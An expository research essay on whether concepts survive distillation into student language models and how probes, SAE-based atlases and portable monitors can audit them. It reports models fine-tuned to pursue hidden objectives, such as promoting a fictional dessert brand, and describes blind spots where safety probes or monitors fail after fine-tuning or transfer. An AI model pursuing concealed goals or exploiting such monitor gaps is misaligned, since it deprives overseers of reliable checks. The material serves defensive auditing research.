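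Frequency alone isn't enough, because the concept also has to affect the outputs the student learns from. Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows this, and also shows that pretraining matters. They trained two students to match a model that had seen only English, starting one from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students matched the English model's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. When they were then fine-tuned on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English model did. The same happened with multiplication and division. Training the students to match outputs therefore hadn't removed the ability from the one that started with it or created it in the other.

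Speed of relearning measures an ability, though, not whether a network has a particular feature. One of the unlearning methods made the teacher's predictions on Korean text as uncertain as possible. A student that imitates this has to recognise Korean to be uncertain only on Korean text, even if it learns no Korean words or grammar. It could therefore share the concept "Korean text" with its teacher but not the knowledge of Korean.

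*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses artificial languages that share their more abstract grammatical rules but differ in the lower-level ones. The representations of different languages are most similar in the middle layers, and their similarity increases with the amount of data and the quality of the model. An abstract concept in a middle layer is therefore a better candidate for sharing than one near the input or output, where activations depend more on particular words.

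However, not all abstract concepts transfer reliably between models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between smaller and larger models of the same family and used them to transfer SAE latents. To classify GPT-2's latents, they had another model rewrite sentences to change the meaning but keep the structure. A latent that fires on the last comma of a list would still fire after the rewrite and count as structural, while one that fires on food would count as semantic. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. An average transfer rate therefore describes few semantic concepts accurately, so it helps to know whether similar concepts have transferred.

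The prior should be lower for a smaller student. In Merullo and colleagues' study, OLMo-1B needed about four times as many examples as OLMo-7B, although three models are too few to establish a trend. A small network may also have one general feature where a large one has several specific ones. Depth affects how a student uses its features. For example, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the circuit for indirect objects had disappeared in DistilGPT-2.

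The choice of distillation loss matters most when the concept rarely changes the likely outputs. In the bird experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, students that matched the teacher's logits mostly kept the altered attribute, while those that matched its probabilities mostly lost it. The choice probably matters less for a pretrained student, because most of its features come from pretraining.

The prior is strong for a concept like "French text", which a pretrained student would almost certainly have without any teacher. Evidence that networks share their common features is nearly irrelevant for a property that matters only in unusual situations, such as whether the person giving instructions is an impostor. Few texts depend on this property, the teacher's outputs reflect it only occasionally, and a student could approximate it with simpler cues, such as an odd email address. The prior then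 depends mainly on whether learning this distinction helped the student during its own training.

### From a prior to a conclusion

A worked example shows how much a prior matters once researchers examine the student. Start with 0.64, the corrected match rate from the earlier illustration. Researchers train a probe for the concept on the student's activations and count the result as positive if the probe predicts the concept well on new text. Suppose that this happens for 90% of students that have the concept and 30% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a positive result is

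(0.64 × 0.9) / (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.3) = 0.576 / 0.684 ≈ 0.84

and after a negative result it is

(0.64 × 0.1) / (0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.7) = 0.064 / 0.316 ≈ 0.20

The same test leads to very different conclusions for the two kinds of concept. The priors of 0.95 and 0.20 below are guesses for a frequent and a rare one:

| Prior | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (frequent concept) | 0.98 | 0.73 |
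| 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 (rare concept) | 0.43 | 0.03 |

For the rare concept, even a positive result leaves it more likely than not that the student lacks it.

The 30% false positive rate allows for probes that succeed by combining other features. In Tsatsos's work, a classifier that saw only the text still reached an AUC of 0.73 on prompts designed so that harmful and harmless requests contain the same alarming words. On a second set of prompts, the probes beat the text classifier by only 0.03 to 0.20. If 60% of students without the concept tested positive, a positive result would raise the probability from 0.64 to only 0.73. Two positive results from independent tests with the original error rates would raise it from 0.64 to 0.94, but two probes trained on similar examples could both pick up the same cues.

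An audit usually involves more than one concept. If a student has each of ten concepts with probability 0.9, and these probabilities are independent, it has all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An auditing method that needs all ten would therefore fail for most students.

Real concepts are unlikely to be independent, since a student with plenty of capacity and broad pretraining is more likely to have all of them. Suppose 80% of students have each concept with probability 0.99, and the other 20% have each with probability 0.54. The average for a single concept is still 0.9, but the probability of having all ten is now about 0.72. In the extreme case where a student has either all ten or none, it is 0.9. Competition for space could have the opposite effect. If every student had room for exactly nine of the ten, each concept could still have a probability of 0.9, but no student would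 have them all.

When concepts are correlated, a result for one also changes the estimates for the others. With the two types of student, finding that one concept is missing makes it 92% likely that the student is of the poorer type, and the probability of each remaining concept drops from 0.90 to about 0.58. If the concepts were independent, it would stay at 0.90. Checking a few concepts in the student therefore helps to judge the rest, provided that the checked concepts are about as rare as the ones of interest.

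### Auditing tools that rely on shared features

Some tools for interpreting models already rely on shared features. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) explicitly builds on the platonic representation hypothesis to avoid training a new SAE for every model. Its "atlas" is an SAE on Gemma-2-2B whose latents already have written labels. The method runs 500,000 short texts through Gemma and the new model, records each feature's highest activation in every text, and fits a map restricted to rotations and reflections. An auditor can then choose a label, such as "chess", and get the corresponding direction in the new model.

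The map returns a direction for every label, whether or not the new model has the concept, so the auditor has to check each one. Puri and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen latents by ranking new texts along each direction and comparing the ranking with the latent's activations in Gemma. The average AUC was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model and layer, but average precision, which measures how well the relevant texts are concentrated at the top, was only 0.36 to 0.49 (chance would give 0.046). The directions separated relevant from irrelevant texts fairly well, but many irrelevant texts ranked alongside the relevant ones. Averaging over 100 concepts would also hide any that failed completely.

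One of the models was the Llama student distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At each of the five layers tested, its AUC was 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the original Llama's, and its average precision was 0.02 to 0.03 lower. This agrees with Tsatsos's evidence that distillation left most existing features usable. Since the atlas comes from Gemma, it doesn't show which features the student shares with DeepSeek-R1.

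Another result is less impressive than it looks. Given example texts for a feature of an instruction-tuned Llama model, Puri and colleagues' method ranked the correct feature first nearly every time, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 out of 1. However, they used only 454 features that had reliable descriptions and responded strongly to the example texts. The chance level they report, 0.015, is for guessing among only those 454.

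They also steered the Llama model by adding the translated directions to its activations, to see whether it would write about the concept. Steering at a single layer achieved 27% to 55% of the possible increase in relevant texts, with better results in later layers. Steering at five layers at once achieved 85%, whereas random directions achieved at most about 7%. These results show that the directions affect what the model writes, but not that the model normally uses them to represent the concept when reading.

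Wu and Che also reuse labelled features, but after fitting a linear map from their dictionary to a new model, they train a small SAE on what the existing features fail to explain. To test the method, they fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. They then ranked the small SAE's latents by how much more active they were when the model pursued the objective. The top latent corresponded to the planted objective in all six runs, whereas with an ordinary SAE on Mistral, the best candidate ranked 12th. Suppressing the six most relevant directions stopped the behaviour completely, although it sometimes made the answers generic.

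The method cannot detect traits that the reference models share, because those traits end up in the dictionary and look normal. Wu and Che acknowledge this limit, and it matters particularly for distillation. If the reference models include the teacher or its other students, a trait that a new student inherited from the teacher may not show up in the remainder at all.

### How often transfer fails, and how to notice

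Probes provide the clearest figures on failure, because researchers can compare a transferred probe with one trained on the target model itself. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between separately trained language models without fitting any map. Both models process the same few hundred example texts, called anchors. For every new text, the method joins a model's activations from all layers into one long vector u and measures the angle between u and the corresponding vector v for each anchor:

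angle = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

This gives one number per anchor, and the list has the same length and order in every model, so a probe trained on one model's list can be applied to another's. Bakker and Louizos also tried moving ordinary probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, but they did no better than chance.

The table shows AUC for some of their tests. The last column is the transferred probe's lead over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) as a share of the lead of a probe trained on the target model:

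| What the probe predicts | Trained on the target | Transferred | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (two choices) | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |
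| The same, with GPT-OSS-20B as the target | 0.785 | 0.524 | 8% |

On average, transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the lead, depending on the kind of task. Two failures show that a probe can fail to transfer even when the model contains the information. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe performed close to chance, but a probe trained on that model worked well. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, where every transferred probe was near chance but the model's own probe remained strong.

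A failed transfer should therefore lower the prior less than a failure to train a probe on the student itself. If transferred probes succeeded in 60% of students that have the concept and in 30% of those that lack it, a failed transfer would lower the prior from 0.64 to about 0.50, instead of to 0.20.

Auditing a distilled student may also require transferring probes in the harder direction, from a larger model to a smaller one. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. Probes transferred to the 1-billion-parameter model performed near chance, and even that model's own probe reached only 0.682. Bakker and Louizos found more generally that transfer was worse when the target model answered fewer questions correctly. A probe transferred from a large teacher to a weak student could therefore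 perform poorly too.

Transfer between models of the same family can work for some concepts and fail for others, even ones as basic as the language of a text. Chen and colleagues translated steering vectors between the 2-billion and 9-billion parameter versions of Gemma-2 to make the models answer in a particular language. The translated vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages.

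*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how often probes fail after a model receives further training, which is closer to the situation of a pretrained student. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in various ways, and retested the unchanged probes. After fine-tuning, AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and fell below 0.70 in about 14%. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, caused drops of at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases. Across all updates, the share of cases with drops of at least 0.05 also varied by concept, from 57% for probes that detect private information to 36% for harmful requests and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe.

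Those last probes used XSTest, the same set of prompts on which Tsatsos trained his. His probes may therefore have survived distillation because the concept they detect is unusually stable, and probes for private information might have done worse. A probe can also keep a high AUC, because it still ranks prompts correctly, when its threshold no longer suits the new model. On his second set of prompts, at the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled students.

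None of these failures is obvious during use, because the probe still produces scores. Some warning signs don't require labelled examples. When Wu and Che replaced Qwen's activations with a reconstruction from the other models' features, the KL divergence from Qwen's original output probabilities was about seven times as large as when Qwen was included in building the dictionary. Bakker and Louizos found that when a safety probe transferred poorly to a new set of texts, those texts also lay further from the anchors. Such signs can show that a student or its data are unusual, but checking whether a particular probe still works requires running labelled examples through the student.

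If the probe fails on those examples, the next step is to train a new one on the student. Duan's new probes for the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the updated activations with the original ones, without using any labels, repaired all 111 failed cases he selected. In these models, fine-tuning had usually moved the concept rather than erased it. If a probe trained on the student also fails, the concept is more likely to be missing, although the student might still encode it in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.
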